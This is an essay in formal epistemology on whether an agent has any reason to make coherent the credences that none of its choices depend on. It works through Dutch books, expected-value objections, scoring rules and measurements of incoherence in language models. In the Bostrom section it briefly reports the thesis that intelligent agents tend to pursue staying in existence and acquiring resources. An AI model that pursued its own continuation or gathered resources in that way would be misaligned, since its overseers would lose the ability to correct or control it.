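# Incoherent credences about matters that never inform an agent's choices

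## Credences, coherence, and beliefs that no choice depends on

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is slightly more likely than not has a credence in rain of perhaps 0.55. An agent here is anything that holds beliefs and makes choices, whether a person or a machine.

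Many philosophers hold that a rational agent's credences obey the laws of probability, a view called probabilism. The familiar defences of it appeal to the practical harm of acting on incoherent credences, such as making bad bets or buying bad insurance. But agents also have credences that none of their choices will ever depend on. It is much less obvious what would be wrong with incoherence in those credences, or why an agent would bother to fix it.

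### The axioms, and a question about sand

The laws in question are the axioms that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov set down in 1933. Titelbaum, in *Precise Credences*, calls them the most generally accepted norms on rational credence. Write c(X) for the agent's credence in X. Then:

- c(X) is never less than 0.
- c(T) = 1 for every tautology T, a tautology being a sentence that is true by its logical form alone, such as "it is raining or it is not".
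- If X and Y cannot both be true, c(X or Y) = c(X) + c(Y).

A set of credences that obeys these axioms is coherent. An agent with credence 0.6 that the number of sand grains in the Sahara is odd, and credence 0.6 that it is not odd, is incoherent. The two propositions can't both be true, so by the addition rule the agent's credence in "odd or not odd" has to be 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. But "odd or not odd" is a tautology, so the credence also has to be 1, and any credence the agent gives it breaks an axiom. Titelbaum lists the general rule that follows from the axioms, c(not X) = 1 − c(X), by which an agent with credence 0.6 in "odd" should have credence 0.4 in "not odd".

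The agent can easily repair the incoherence without learning anything about sand, by subtracting one credence from 1 to get the other. The axioms don't determine which of the two numbers should change. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 are coherent and fit what little evidence there is, but the axioms equally allow 0.9 and 0.1, which would be unreasonable.

### A digit of pi

Arithmetic fixes every digit of pi, so the claim that a particular digit is 7 is either necessarily true, in which case an agent's credence in it ought to be 1, or necessarily false, in which case it ought to be 0. A credence of 0.1 is therefore wrong even for a very remote digit that nobody has computed, although it looks exactly right because there are ten possible digits and the agent knows of nothing that favours any of them.

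Whether the axioms forbid the agent's credence of 0.1 that the digit is 7 depends on how the second axiom is stated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives that axiom in three strengths, requiring certainty of every tautology of propositional logic, of every logical truth, or of every necessary truth. The weakest version allows 0.1, because "the digit is 7" contains no "and", "or" or "not" that could make it a tautology. The strongest version directly rules out any credence except 0 or 1. The middle version does the same for an agent that is certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, because those axioms either logically imply that the digit is 7 or logically imply that it is not.

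Logical omniscience is certainty of every logical truth. Even the weak version of the axiom requires a good deal of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) notes that anyone who satisfies probabilism must be certain of every tautology, however long.

The pi failure differs in kind from the sand failure. Suppose the agent gives 0.1 to each of the ten possible digits and 0.9 to the denial of each. The ten credences sum to 1, and each one sums to 1 with its own denial, so the agent's credences about the digit fit with one another. The fault is that they conflict with the result of a calculation the agent has not done. The encyclopedia's entry on epistemic utility makes the same distinction between the addition rule, which constrains how credences relate to each other, and the requirement of certainty about tautologies, which does not.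 It therefore considers it a little misleading to call probabilism as a whole a coherence constraint.

So consistency alone will not correct the agent's credence about the digit of pi. The agent has to compute the digit or guess. If it guesses by dropping its credence in "7" from 0.1 to 0, it has a good chance of reaching the value that the axioms require, but it will have learned nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch books makes a similar point about people who must post odds on a sentence they know to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. Extreme odds might save them money, but intermediate odds reflect their evidence better.

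The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that a person who had to risk money on a remote digit of pi would need to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking calls the problem "entirely general" because the theory implies that people should act on the logical consequences of everything they know, and pi is just a vivid example. Without a bet, computing the digit would still have a cost, but there would be no prize to offset it.

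### What makes a credence idle

An idle credence is one that none of the agent's choices depends on. This definition covers three situations, and an argument that works in one can fail in another.

An agent may never use some of its credences. Perhaps nobody offers it a bet on the sand in the desert, and none of its plans depend on whether the number of grains is odd or even. But the agent could hardly have known that beforehand. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) works out the value of a credence to an agent who doesn't yet know which decisions it will face. Someone with credence 0.3 in rain may have to decide whether to carry an umbrella, whether to drive or walk, or whether to take a bet. The value of the credence is an average over the good and bad decisions it might lead to. On this account, a credence that is never used may still have been worth getting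 right, because the agent might have needed it.

If, however, the agent is certain that it will never use the credence, every decision that depends on the sand has weight zero in the average, so the average is the same whether the agent's credences are 0.6 and 0.6 or 0.5 and 0.5. The agent then has no practical reason to fix them, though it would have a slight one if it thought such a decision was merely very unlikely. Its certainty may be misplaced. Someone might offer it a bet on the sand the next day, and it could lose money because of an incoherence that, from its own point of view, it had no reason to fix.

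Finally, the credence may have no link to action, so that no choice the agent could face would draw on it. The stock example is a Zen monk, introduced by Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek in 2007, who has opinions about the world but no preferences, so no bet could attract or repel him. *Betting against the Zen Monk* (2019) counts him among the cases that have put many philosophers off any account of belief that ties it closely to preference. A machine might come near the monk's condition by design, if one part of it stored estimates that its planning routines could not read. Incoherence in such a credence would do the agent no practical harm. But if believing something to a degree just is being prepared to act on it to that degree, it is no longer clear that the agent has a credence of 0.6 at all.

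The Sahara credence can fall into any of these categories, depending on who holds it. For most people it is merely unused. It is nearly unusable, since nobody could count the grains to settle a bet, but a person might still have to guess the answer, for a prize or out of politeness.

### Defect, reason and motive

Three questions about idle credences are easy to confuse: whether the credence is defective, whether the agent has a reason to repair it, and whether the agent will be moved to repair it.

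One can hold that incoherent credences are defective without holding that the agent should repair them. The encyclopedia's entry on Dutch books comes close to this view. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair by the agent's own credences but together lose in every possible case. The entry concludes that, under idealized assumptions about how credences bear on the evaluation of options, the Dutch book argument does expose incoherence as a flaw. But it doubts that rationality requires agents to try to remove such flaws when they result from failing to grasp a subtle logical truth, and says that for most agents the attempt would be "both hopeless and counterproductive". Titelbaum prefers, strictly speaking, to assess the rationality of credences rather than of the agents who hold them. A set of credences can then be at fault even if the agent is not, for example because the agent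 had more important things to do than compute digits of pi.

An agent can also have a reason to improve its credences without being motivated to do so. Imagine a navigation system whose only goal is to deliver cargo on time. Suppose its credences about the Sahara fall short of some standard, such as truth, and that this standard gives any believer a reason to do better. Whether the system would spend even a second of computing time on them still depends on how it works and what it cares about. Conversely, an agent with no reason to make its idle credences coherent might have coherent ones anyway, because its habits of inference produce them.

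Much of the argument depends on outcome-based reasons. An outcome-based reason to change a belief comes only from the results of the actions the belief would guide. Careful planning, solvency and survival all give an agent reasons of this kind to keep the beliefs it uses coherent. The puzzle is that an idle credence guides no actions, so the agent has no outcome-based reason to make it coherent.

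### Why the question arises for AI

A machine might have much more power than people do to rewrite the way it reasons, and people would like to predict how it would use that power. *optimized agent appears coherent* argues that violations of coherence correspond to behaviour that is destructive or plainly worse than some available alternative, and that strong and general enough optimization will remove such behaviour wherever the better alternative is easy to compute. It concludes that, other things being equal, human observers should not expect to be able to name in advance any incoherence in the behaviour of a highly optimized agent.

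The conclusion is about behaviour, and it applies only when incoherence is easy to correct. Neither example clearly meets both conditions. The remote digit of pi takes a lot of computation to find. The sand credences are easy to correct, but if no choice depends on them, they don't affect behaviour, so the optimization has nothing to remove. A system that could inspect and revise its own reasoning might find the two credences of 0.6, confirm that nothing depends on them, and leave them unchanged, much as a programmer leaves a misspelling in a comment that the compiler skips.

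Present-day language models give only indirect evidence on this. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) put related questions to seven leading models in separate calls, so that they could not see their earlier answers. The models almost always passed simple checks, such as whether their probabilities for a statement and its denial summed to 1. But when they had to account for something the evidence left unstated, such as whether a news source was careful, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro gave direct answers that disagreed with what their answers to the component questions implied. The disagreement persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

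The sand-type failure also persists. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports how far the probabilities for a statement and its denial are from summing to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with publicly available weights, the gap was 0.293 when the researchers took the probabilities from the model's first output token, and 0.122 when they used the number the model wrote in words or figures. For Jev, a system that returns probabilities directly, it was 0.064. For comparison, the sand credences overshoot by 0.2. Qwen looks more than twice as incoherent under the first method as under the second, which is a little unsettling.

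These results don't measure credences that inform no choice, because asking a model for a probability makes it choose what to say. But they do show why people might care about beliefs that the model itself has no use for. Potash observes that a predictor that breaks the probability laws gives answers that depend on how the questioner breaks up the question. People may one day ask an AI about something that never figured in any of its plans, and they would want its answer to be coherent.

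### Five answers

Does an agent have any reason to make its credences coherent when none of its choices depend on them? If not, what else could make them coherent? There are five main answers.

- Outcomes give no reason: a credence that guides no action cannot make any action turn out worse, so the agent gains nothing by repairing it.
- Outcomes give a reason after all, because an agent can seldom be certain which of its beliefs it will need, and does well to keep even the unlikely ones in order.
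- Belief answers to truth, and 0.6 with 0.6 is a faulty pair whatever its use, since another pair lies closer to the truth however many grains there are.
- Coherence is a byproduct: the training and the methods of reasoning that bring order to an agent's useful beliefs bring it to the useless ones as well.
- An unused credence has no definite value, so where no choice would ever separate 0.6 from 0.5 there is no incoherent number in the agent to repair.

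## The view that outcomes give no reason to repair such beliefs

The best-known practical argument against incoherent credences is about betting. Frank Ramsey mentioned it in passing in 1926, and philosophers have disagreed ever since about what it shows. If somebody will actually bet with the agent, the incoherence can lead to a real loss. The argument is much weaker against a credence that never informs a choice, and a theorem about choices of every kind, including bets, explains why.

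### Two tickets on the sand

Suppose a bookmaker sells two tickets. One pays a dollar if the number of grains in the Sahara is odd, and the other pays a dollar if it isn't. On the standard assumption, an agent's credence in a proposition is the price at which it would buy or sell a one-dollar ticket on that proposition. An agent with credence 0.6 in each proposition therefore buys both tickets at 60 cents, paying $1.20 in all. Exactly one ticket wins, so the agent collects $1.00 and loses 20 cents, however many grains there are.

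The two tickets form a Dutch book, which a bookmaker can arrange without knowing anything about sand. In 1937 Bruno de Finetti proved that betting prices that break the probability axioms always allow such a book. In 1955 Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse, that coherent prices never allow one. For example, an agent with coherent credences of 0.9 and 0.1 would pay $1.00 for the pair of tickets and get $1.00 back.

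*Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) is named for this pattern of argument, in which a state of mind is condemned because of the choices it leads to. A credence that never informs a choice can't be condemned on these grounds.

### What has to happen before the agent loses

An agent loses money to a Dutch book only if somebody offers the bets, the agent accepts them, and somebody settles them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch books observes that an incoherent agent may never meet a clever bookmaker, and can always refuse to bet if it does. Schwarz's *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* quotes the philosopher David Lewis on how rare such bookmakers are: "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around".

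Settlement is the hardest condition to meet for bets on the number of grains of sand in the Sahara, because nobody can count them. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey raised the same difficulty about bets on distant planets, where the owner of a winning ticket may die before anyone learns the truth. He answered that the laws of probability should be the same for planets as for ball games. This is sensible, but it defends the laws by appealing to uniformity and no longer to anyone's losses.

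The direction of the bets matters too. If a customer buys both tickets from the agent at 60 cents each, the agent takes in $1.20, pays out $1.00 and is 20 cents richer. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book". An incoherent agent therefore can't infer from its incoherence alone that it will lose money. The example doesn't show that incoherence is profitable in general, since an agent with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would also have made the same sale.

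We can close these gaps by stipulating that the agent must post prices, that an opponent chooses which side of each bet to take, and that the opponent wants to win. According to the encyclopedia entry, it is then prudent to post coherent prices. But the agent can do that by pricing each ticket at 50 cents while still believing each proposition to degree 0.6. So even then, the threatened loss is a reason to change the prices, and only indirectly a reason to change the beliefs.

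### Whether the agent would pay 60 cents

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, asks why an incoherent agent should accept bets at prices that guarantee it a loss. He proposes evaluating bets like any other action, by multiplying the value of each outcome by the agent's credence in it and adding the results. At 60 cents, the ticket on "odd" gains the agent 40 cents if the number is odd and loses it 60 cents if not. The agent has credence 0.6 in each outcome, so the sum is 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.6 × 0.60, or −0.12, and the agent declines the ticket.

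On this rule, the agent breaks even at a price equal to its credence in the proposition divided by the sum of its credences in the proposition and its denial. For the sand, that is 0.6/1.2, or 50 cents. The two tickets together then cost $1.00 and return $1.00. The agent accepts a bet on the sand only if it would gain at least as much in one case as it would lose in the other, so no combination of these bets can lose money in both cases.

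Hedden concludes that the Dutch book argument can't establish the rule c(not X) = 1 − c(X), because it has to assume that rule to get the agent to bet at the required prices. Pettigrew offers two replies in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (2018). One is that an agent may pay any price that the traditional link between credences and prices requires or permits. The sand agent may then pay 60 cents, and so may end up 20 cents poorer. But this is a weaker threat than the one the argument began with, because the agent may also decline to pay that price.

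Schwarz tries to rescue the argument without assuming that the agent ever meets a bookmaker. For any incoherent agent, he imagines a counterpart with the same credences who cares only about the money in the transaction at hand and who does receive the ruinous offers. The counterpart loses money it could have kept. Its desires are odd but not irrational, and it maximizes expected value, so the fault must lie in its credences, which the original agent shares. Schwarz is somewhat uneasy about one step, because a counterpart that ignores its total wealth has not obviously failed when that total falls. If the argument works, it shows that the sand credences are defective. But it gives the original agent no new reason to expect a worse outcome, because only the counterpart loses the 20 cents.

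### Bostrom on incoherence without bookmakers

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) applies these doubts to artificial agents, although its best-known thesis might lead one to expect any sufficiently intelligent machine to make all its credences coherent. The thesis is that intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. They will also tend to improve their reasoning, because an agent that reasons better is more likely to get what it wants.

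Bostrom argues that the possibility of a Dutch book gives agents no "strong general instrumental reasons" to remove every incoherence from their credences. An agent that expects no savvy bookmakers, or that has a policy of not betting, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs. It may even benefit, for example by saving mental effort or making a good impression on others. An agent with access to reliable experts may also have little use for knowledge of its own. Bostrom compares such an agent to the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock to live on and then digests part of its brain.

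The words "strong" and "general" leave room for exceptions. The main one in the paper is an agent with nearly unlimited goals that is in a position to become the first superintelligence and thereby to shape the future as it likes. Such an agent, Bostrom says, would place a very high instrumental value on improving its own mind. But the value comes from the decisions that the improved mind would make. If the parity of the sand bears on none of those decisions, even this agent gets nothing from correcting its credences about it. (An agent whose goal was to count the grains would be another matter. Bostrom uses a machine that wants only to count the sand on Boracay as an example of how strange a final goal can be.)

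Bostrom states the principle more exactly in a footnote. In formal models, the value of a piece of information is the expected value of the best decisions the agent could make with it, minus the expected value of the best decisions it could make without it. This value is never negative, and it is zero for any information that the agent knows will never affect a decision. Bostrom adds that the models ignore two things that are often important in practice: an agent may value knowledge for its own sake, and other agents may be able to see into its mind. A trading partner who could read the machine's credences might refuse to deal with it on finding 0.6 and 0.6. The incoherence would then harm the machine even though it never acted on the sand credences.

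The footnote is about acquiring information, but the sand agent only needs to make two credences coherent with each other. To apply the principle to this case, one has to work out how valuable the credences themselves are to an agent that uses them to make choices.

### The umbrella

Levinstein begins with a woman called Alice, who has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Her payoffs are as follows.

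| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | −1 | −2 |
| Leave it at home | −4 | 0 |

If Alice's credence in rain is x, the expected value of carrying the umbrella is −x − 2(1 − x), which simplifies to x − 2. The expected value of leaving it at home is −4x. Carrying it is better when x − 2 > −4x, which means x > 2/5. Alice will therefore carry the umbrella whether her credence is 0.45 or 0.95. For this one choice, it matters only whether her credence is above or below 2/5.

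The cutoff also determines how the loss from a mistake divides between rain and dry weather. If it rains and she has no umbrella, she is 3 units worse off than she could have been. If it stays dry and she is carrying one, she is 2 units worse off. The two losses add up to 5, which Levinstein calls the stakes, and their shares are 3/5 and 2/5. In general, when a choice has cutoff q and stakes W, the agent loses (1 − q)W by failing to act on a true proposition and qW by acting on a false one.

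Buying a ticket fits the same description. If a one-dollar ticket on "odd" costs 60 cents, the cutoff is 0.6 and the stakes are one dollar. An agent that wrongly declines the ticket misses a gain of 40 cents, and one that wrongly buys it loses 60 cents. A choice among several options also fits, because one can compare any option with the best of the others.

### Averaging over choices the agent may face

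Alice doesn't usually know in advance which choices will depend on her credence in rain. To value the credence, she has to consider how much a choice with each cutoff from 0 to 1 would matter, which the decision weight m(q) measures. It is the probability density that Alice assigns to facing a choice with cutoff q, multiplied by the stakes she expects such a choice to have. She needs a density because, with infinitely many possible cutoffs, the probability of any exact one is usually zero. The weight includes stakes because a hand of blackjack matters far more at a thousand-dollar table than at a one-dollar table, although the odds are the same.

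Suppose Alice has credence x in some proposition. If the proposition is true, she goes wrong in the choices whose cutoffs lie above x, where she is too doubtful to act. Each of those mistakes costs 1 − q per unit of stakes. If the proposition is false, she goes wrong in the choices whose cutoffs lie below x, at a cost of q each. Adding up the costs, with m(q) as the weight, gives her credence an expected penalty in each case:

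- If the proposition is true: the integral from x to 1 of (1 − q) m(q) dq.
- If the proposition is false: the integral from 0 to x of q m(q) dq.

A scoring rule assigns a credence one penalty if the proposition is true and another if it is false. The rule is proper if, when expected penalties are calculated with any coherent credence, no other credence has a lower expected penalty than that one. It is strictly proper if every other credence has a higher one. The two integrals always form a proper scoring rule. They form a strictly proper one when m is positive almost everywhere, which means that Alice doesn't rule out any range of cutoffs.

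The theorem behind this comes from Schervish (1989), *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, a statistics paper on how to compare two forecasters. The theorem also includes the converse, that practically every proper scoring rule corresponds to some weighting of possible choices. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a short proof for smooth rules. If a rule is proper, an agent with credence t can't expect to gain by raising or lowering t. So t times the slope of the penalty for a true proposition, plus 1 − t times the slope of the penalty for a false one, must be zero. That fixes the ratio between the two slopes at every t, so a single function m can generate both penalties. Here the penalties are just the expected losses from bad decisions, though many philosophers use the same rules to measure pure accuracy, without reference to choices.

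### What the repair is worth

If both sand propositions have the same decision weight c at every cutoff, the integrals become c(1 − x)²/2 for a true proposition and cx²/2 for a false one. Each is c/2 times the Brier score, which is the squared distance between credence and truth value. A weight of 1 would suit an agent that expects a stranger to offer it a one-dollar ticket on each proposition, at a price drawn at random between zero and a dollar.

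At a credence of 0.6, the penalty is 0.08c for a true proposition and 0.18c for a false one. Exactly one of the two sand propositions is true, so the agent's total penalty is 0.26c whichever one it is. With both credences at 0.5, each penalty is 0.125c and the total is 0.25c.

| Credences in "odd" and "not odd" | Total penalty if odd | Total penalty if not odd |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.26c | 0.26c |
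| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25c | 0.25c |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.01c | 0.81c |

The agent saves 0.01c by moving from credences of 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.5, however many grains there are. Not every coherent pair guarantees a saving. Credences of 0.9 and 0.1 would do far better if the number were odd and far worse if it were even.

The saving of 0.01c is the loss from the Dutch book, averaged over prices. When both credences drop from 0.6 to 0.5, the agent's behaviour changes only at cutoffs between 0.5 and 0.6. At a price of 55 cents, for example, the agent buys both tickets before the repair, spending $1.10 to get $1 back, and buys neither after it. The overpayment at a price q is 2q − 1, and its integral from 0.5 to 0.6 is 0.01, so the repair is worth one cent when c is 1 and the stakes are in dollars.

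The saving depends partly on the assumption that the sand agent decides about each ticket using only its credence in that ticket's proposition. Levinstein can take this for granted because his Alice is coherent, so her credence in "no rain" is always 1 minus her credence in rain. Under Hedden's rule, an agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 makes the same choices as one with 0.5 and 0.5, so there is no saving.

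The other assumption is that both propositions carry the same weight. If choices about "odd" carried three times the weight of choices about "not odd" at every cutoff, the agent would do better in both cases by moving to 0.55 and 0.45. If only "odd" carried any weight, no change would guarantee an improvement. A credence of 0.6 in "odd" is fine by itself, and the agent could keep the unused 0.6 in "not odd" without harm. Incoherence is certain to make the agent worse off only when it uses both of the conflicting credences.

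### Why the comparison goes case by case

A coherent agent can evaluate another credence by calculating its expected penalty. If the agent's own credence in a proposition is x, it multiplies the penalty if the proposition is true by x and the penalty if it is false by 1 − x, then adds the results. The sand agent has no clear way to do this, because it could weight the penalty for "not odd" by 0.6, its credence in that proposition, or by 0.4, which is 1 minus its credence in "odd". If it uses 0.6 for both penalties, its weights sum to 1.2, and it values a guaranteed dollar at $1.20.

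Hedden replies that the formula still produces a number for incoherent credences. He calls this number "schmexpected utility" and argues that it is a reasonable guide to action. He may be right, but a critic who denies that an incoherent agent has any expectations will not accept a conclusion that depends on one. The comparison in the table avoids this dispute because the coherent pair has the lower penalty whether or not the number is odd. The agent can therefore see that the change is an improvement without deciding how to weight the two cases.

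### When the weight is zero

If the agent is certain that no choice will ever depend on the parity of the sand, m(q) is zero at every q, so both integrals are zero for every value of x. Every pair of credences then has a penalty of zero, whether the parity is even or odd. This includes 0.6 and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, and even certainty in both propositions. The results of its actions therefore give the agent no reason to prefer a coherent pair to an incoherent one, and even the slightest disadvantage of changing its credences would be a reason not to.

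Schervish's theorem goes further than the point about bookmakers because it also covers everyday choices, such as whether to carry an umbrella or buy insurance. It therefore still applies if a defender of the Dutch book replies that bets stand in for choices in general, which even an agent that never gambles has to make. If none of an agent's choices depends on the credence, incoherence can't cause any practical loss, at least through the actions that the credence guides.

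The weight can also be zero over part of the range. Levinstein gives the example of a credence that one's house will burn down in the coming year. The difference between 0.01 and 0.0001 greatly affects what an owner should pay for insurance, but the difference between one in a million and one in ten million has almost no effect. So some differences in a credence may never affect an agent's choices, even if the agent uses that credence every day. If no choice about the sand had a cutoff between 0.5 and 0.6, changing the credences from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.5 would gain the agent nothing, even if it often made choices at other cutoffs.

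### How sure the agent has to be

The result holds only if the agent is certain that it will never use the credence. If the agent thinks it might face a choice about the sand, m is above zero somewhere, and the incoherence can produce an expected loss even if the choice never comes.

Levinstein says that a credence about whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is even counts for little in the overall value of a person's credences, because the person is much more likely to face a bet on rain. The weight of that credence is small but not zero, so the claim that outcomes give no reason for repair doesn't cover it. The claim does cover a credence that no choice can draw on, such as an estimate stored where a machine's planning routines can't read it, because its actual weight is zero. The machine may not know this, however. If it wrongly believes that its planner uses the estimate,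 it will assign the estimate a positive weight and see a benefit in repairs that can't make any difference.

The agent estimates the decision weight from its credences about which choices will come up and its expectations about how much they will matter, and it can be wrong about both.

An agent's credences about which choices it will face can be incoherent too. Suppose a machine has credence 1 that no choice will ever depend on the sand, and also credence 0.1 that one will. The decision weight is zero on the first credence and positive on the second. Levinstein avoids the problem by assuming that the agent is coherent, on the ground that it would otherwise be open to Dutch books. An agent without that coherence has to settle its beliefs about which choices it will face before it can tell whether its beliefs about the sand are worth repairing. Its beliefs about future choices therefore affect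 what it decides to repair.

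## The view that outcomes give a reason after all

Some AI theorists expect advanced machines to make their own reasoning coherent whatever their goals, because faults in reasoning get in the way of almost any goal. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, argued that machines able to improve themselves will converge on an architecture derived from John von Neumann's work in economics, and will divide their physical and computational resources according to a universal principle. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, added that such machines will be driven to express their goals as utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how much the machine wants it, and will strive to act roughly like rational economic agents. Such an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which it needs credences to calculate.

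Omohundro's 2008 claim is about how machines will act, and a machine could act well while holding incoherent credences about sand. Omohundro also counts efficiency among the drives of a self-improving system. An efficient machine won't use computing time to correct two credences of 0.6 unless the correction brings some benefit.

### An apple for less than an apple

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tries to show what an agent would gain from being coherent. He looks for cases where an agent follows a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would have served it better by its own standards. He borrows an example from Omohundro, in which someone prefers being in Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. That person will waste a lot of time taking taxis between them.

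His example for credences is a person who thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. Someone offers this person 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple now. The person values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they give up an apple and get 0.8 back. The sand agent's credences sum to 1.2 instead of 1.3, so it values the same offer at 0.96 apples and turns it down. But it would accept an offer of 0.85 apples for each outcome, which it values at 1.02.

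Credences that sum to less than 1 also cause trouble. If an agent's credences in all the possible outcomes sum to 0.9, it values a guaranteed 1.1 apples at 0.99 apples and refuses to trade one apple for them.

This is simpler than a Dutch book, because the person loses through a single trade and nobody has to buy and sell tickets at the same price. Its weakness is that the person values the offer at 1.04 apples by adding up its worth in the two cases, but values the apple in hand at exactly 1. The person would also keep that apple in both cases, so by the same method it is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3 apples. Someone who evaluates both options in the same way therefore keeps the apple. Hedden's objection to the Dutch book applies equally here.

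Yudkowsky calls these demonstrations intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and he grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He also makes clear that they concern outward behaviour. In one of his examples, a hospital administrator spends a fixed budget to save as many lives as possible. The administrator's spending will look as if he put a consistent price on a life, though he may never have thought of one. Similarly, a machine could make every choice as a coherent agent would and still have credences of 0.6 and 0.6 stored somewhere, as long as those numbers never affected a choice.

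### What the theorems establish about credences

Yudkowsky points to Cox's theorem and Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for rigorous versions of the argument. People often also cite a theorem by von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern and another by Savage. None of the four shows that an agent with incoherent credences must follow a dominated strategy.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given and prove that an agent whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility. Savage derives the probabilities from the agent's preferences, but he also starts from conditions on those preferences and proves nothing about losses. Cox's theorem shows that degrees of belief that meet certain conditions can be translated into probabilities. An agent that violates the conditions of any of these theorems may or may not be worse off as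 a result.

Wald's theorem does concern dominated strategies, specifically policies that tell an agent what to do after each possible observation. A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility under some probability distribution that rules out none of the possible circumstances. The theorem assumes that the agent can rank its options consistently. More importantly for idle credences, it requires only that such a distribution exist, not that the agent believe it. If a policy never takes into account whether the number of sand grains is odd or even, distributions with many different probabilities for "odd" will fit it equally well, whatever credence the agent has stored.

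That leaves the Dutch book theorem, which does connect incoherent credences with certain loss. But it shows only that someone could induce the agent to lose. Suppose the agent has bought the ticket on "odd" for 60 cents, and a bookmaker now offers it the ticket on "not odd" for 60 cents. If the agent considers everything it holds before each purchase, it can see that the two tickets would cost $1.20 together and pay only $1.00, and it can decline the second without changing either credence.

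So an agent has an outcome-based reason to repair an unused belief only if the belief can somehow come to affect a choice.

### What a one-in-a-million choice is worth

That happens most simply when an unlikely choice arises. The decision weight is zero only if the agent is certain that no such choice will arise, and an agent can seldom be certain of that. For example, somebody might run a sweepstake on the sand, or a quiz might include a question about it.

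Suppose the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it will face a choice about "odd", with stakes of $1,000 and every cutoff equally likely, and thinks the same about "not odd". Then the weight c is 0.000001 × 1,000 = 0.001. Lowering both credences from 0.6 to 0.5 saves 0.01c, so the repair is worth $0.00001, or a thousandth of a cent. Repairing a million such pairs would be worth $10.

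The loss from incoherence depends on its size. If both credences are x, moving both to 0.5 reduces the loss by c(x − 0.5)², so doubling the distance from 0.5 quadruples the reduction. The loss also depends on which cutoffs carry the highest stakes. Levinstein shows that weighting each cutoff q by 1/(q(1 − q)), which rises steeply as q approaches 0 or 1, produces the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. The logarithmic score's penalty is the negative logarithm of the agent's credence in whatever turned out to be true. This score suits an agent whose most important choices involve near-certainties, such as whether to insure against a rare disaster.

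The table gives the value of moving both credences to 0.5. The even weight is 0.001 at every cutoff. The other weight at a cutoff of q is 0.001/(4q(1 − q)), which is also 0.001 when q is 0.5 and rises as q approaches 0 or 1.

| Credence in "odd" and in "not odd" | Gain with even weight | Gain with weight rising towards the extremes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.00004 cents | 0.00004 cents |
| 0.6 | 0.001 cents | 0.001 cents |
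| 0.9 | 0.016 cents | 0.026 cents |
| 0.99 | 0.024 cents | 0.081 cents |
| 1 | 0.025 cents | no upper limit |

The bottom right cell has no upper limit because an agent certain of both propositions would buy either ticket at any price below a dollar, and under this weighting the stakes grow without bound as the price approaches a dollar. So an agent worried about unlikely choices should first look for conflicting pairs of near-certainties. It can leave conflicting credences of around 0.6 until later, and may never need to fix them.

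An agent might do better to delete these credences. Bostrom points out that an agent has a reason to discard part of its own goals if storing that part takes a lot of resources compared with the chance that it will ever make a difference. The same reasoning applies to credences. If storing a pair of credences and keeping them coherent costs more than a thousandth of a cent, a machine could drop both and work out new ones from its evidence if anyone asked.

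Some philosophers think so slight a chance can be ignored. David Christensen imagines a husband and wife who share their money but disagree about rain. One has a credence of 25% and the other 50%, so a bookmaker who bets with each of them separately can be sure of making a dollar. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, reply that a couple standing in a car park doesn't normally need to consider the possibility that a clever bookmaker is there too. The disagreement does matter once they are in the shop buying dinner. She may buy strawberries and cheese for a picnic while he buys a roast to eat by the fire, and then they have wasted money without any bookmaker. Levinstein gives the car park case a tiny weight and Easwaran and Stern ignore it, but the practical difference seems small, since both views put nearly all the weight on the plans the agent actually has.

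### When an unused belief feeds a used one

A credence can affect choices that have nothing to do with its subject, because agents calculate some credences from others. Suppose a coin has a 0.5 probability of landing heads whether or not the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd. An agent that calculates its credence in heads by averaging over the two cases ought to get 0.5. But if it weights each case by its own credence of 0.6, it gets 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6.

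Now someone offers the agent a ticket for 55 cents that pays a dollar if the coin lands heads. The agent buys only if its credence in heads is above 0.55. With a credence of 0.5 it would decline, but with 0.6 it buys and loses 5 cents on average.

No sensible person would consider the Sahara when betting on a coin, but a program might if it calculates every probability by summing over all the combinations of variables in its model. If it averages over four unrelated pairs like the sand pair, it multiplies the right answer by 1.2 four times and gets a credence in heads of about 1.04, which is impossible because a credence can't exceed 1.

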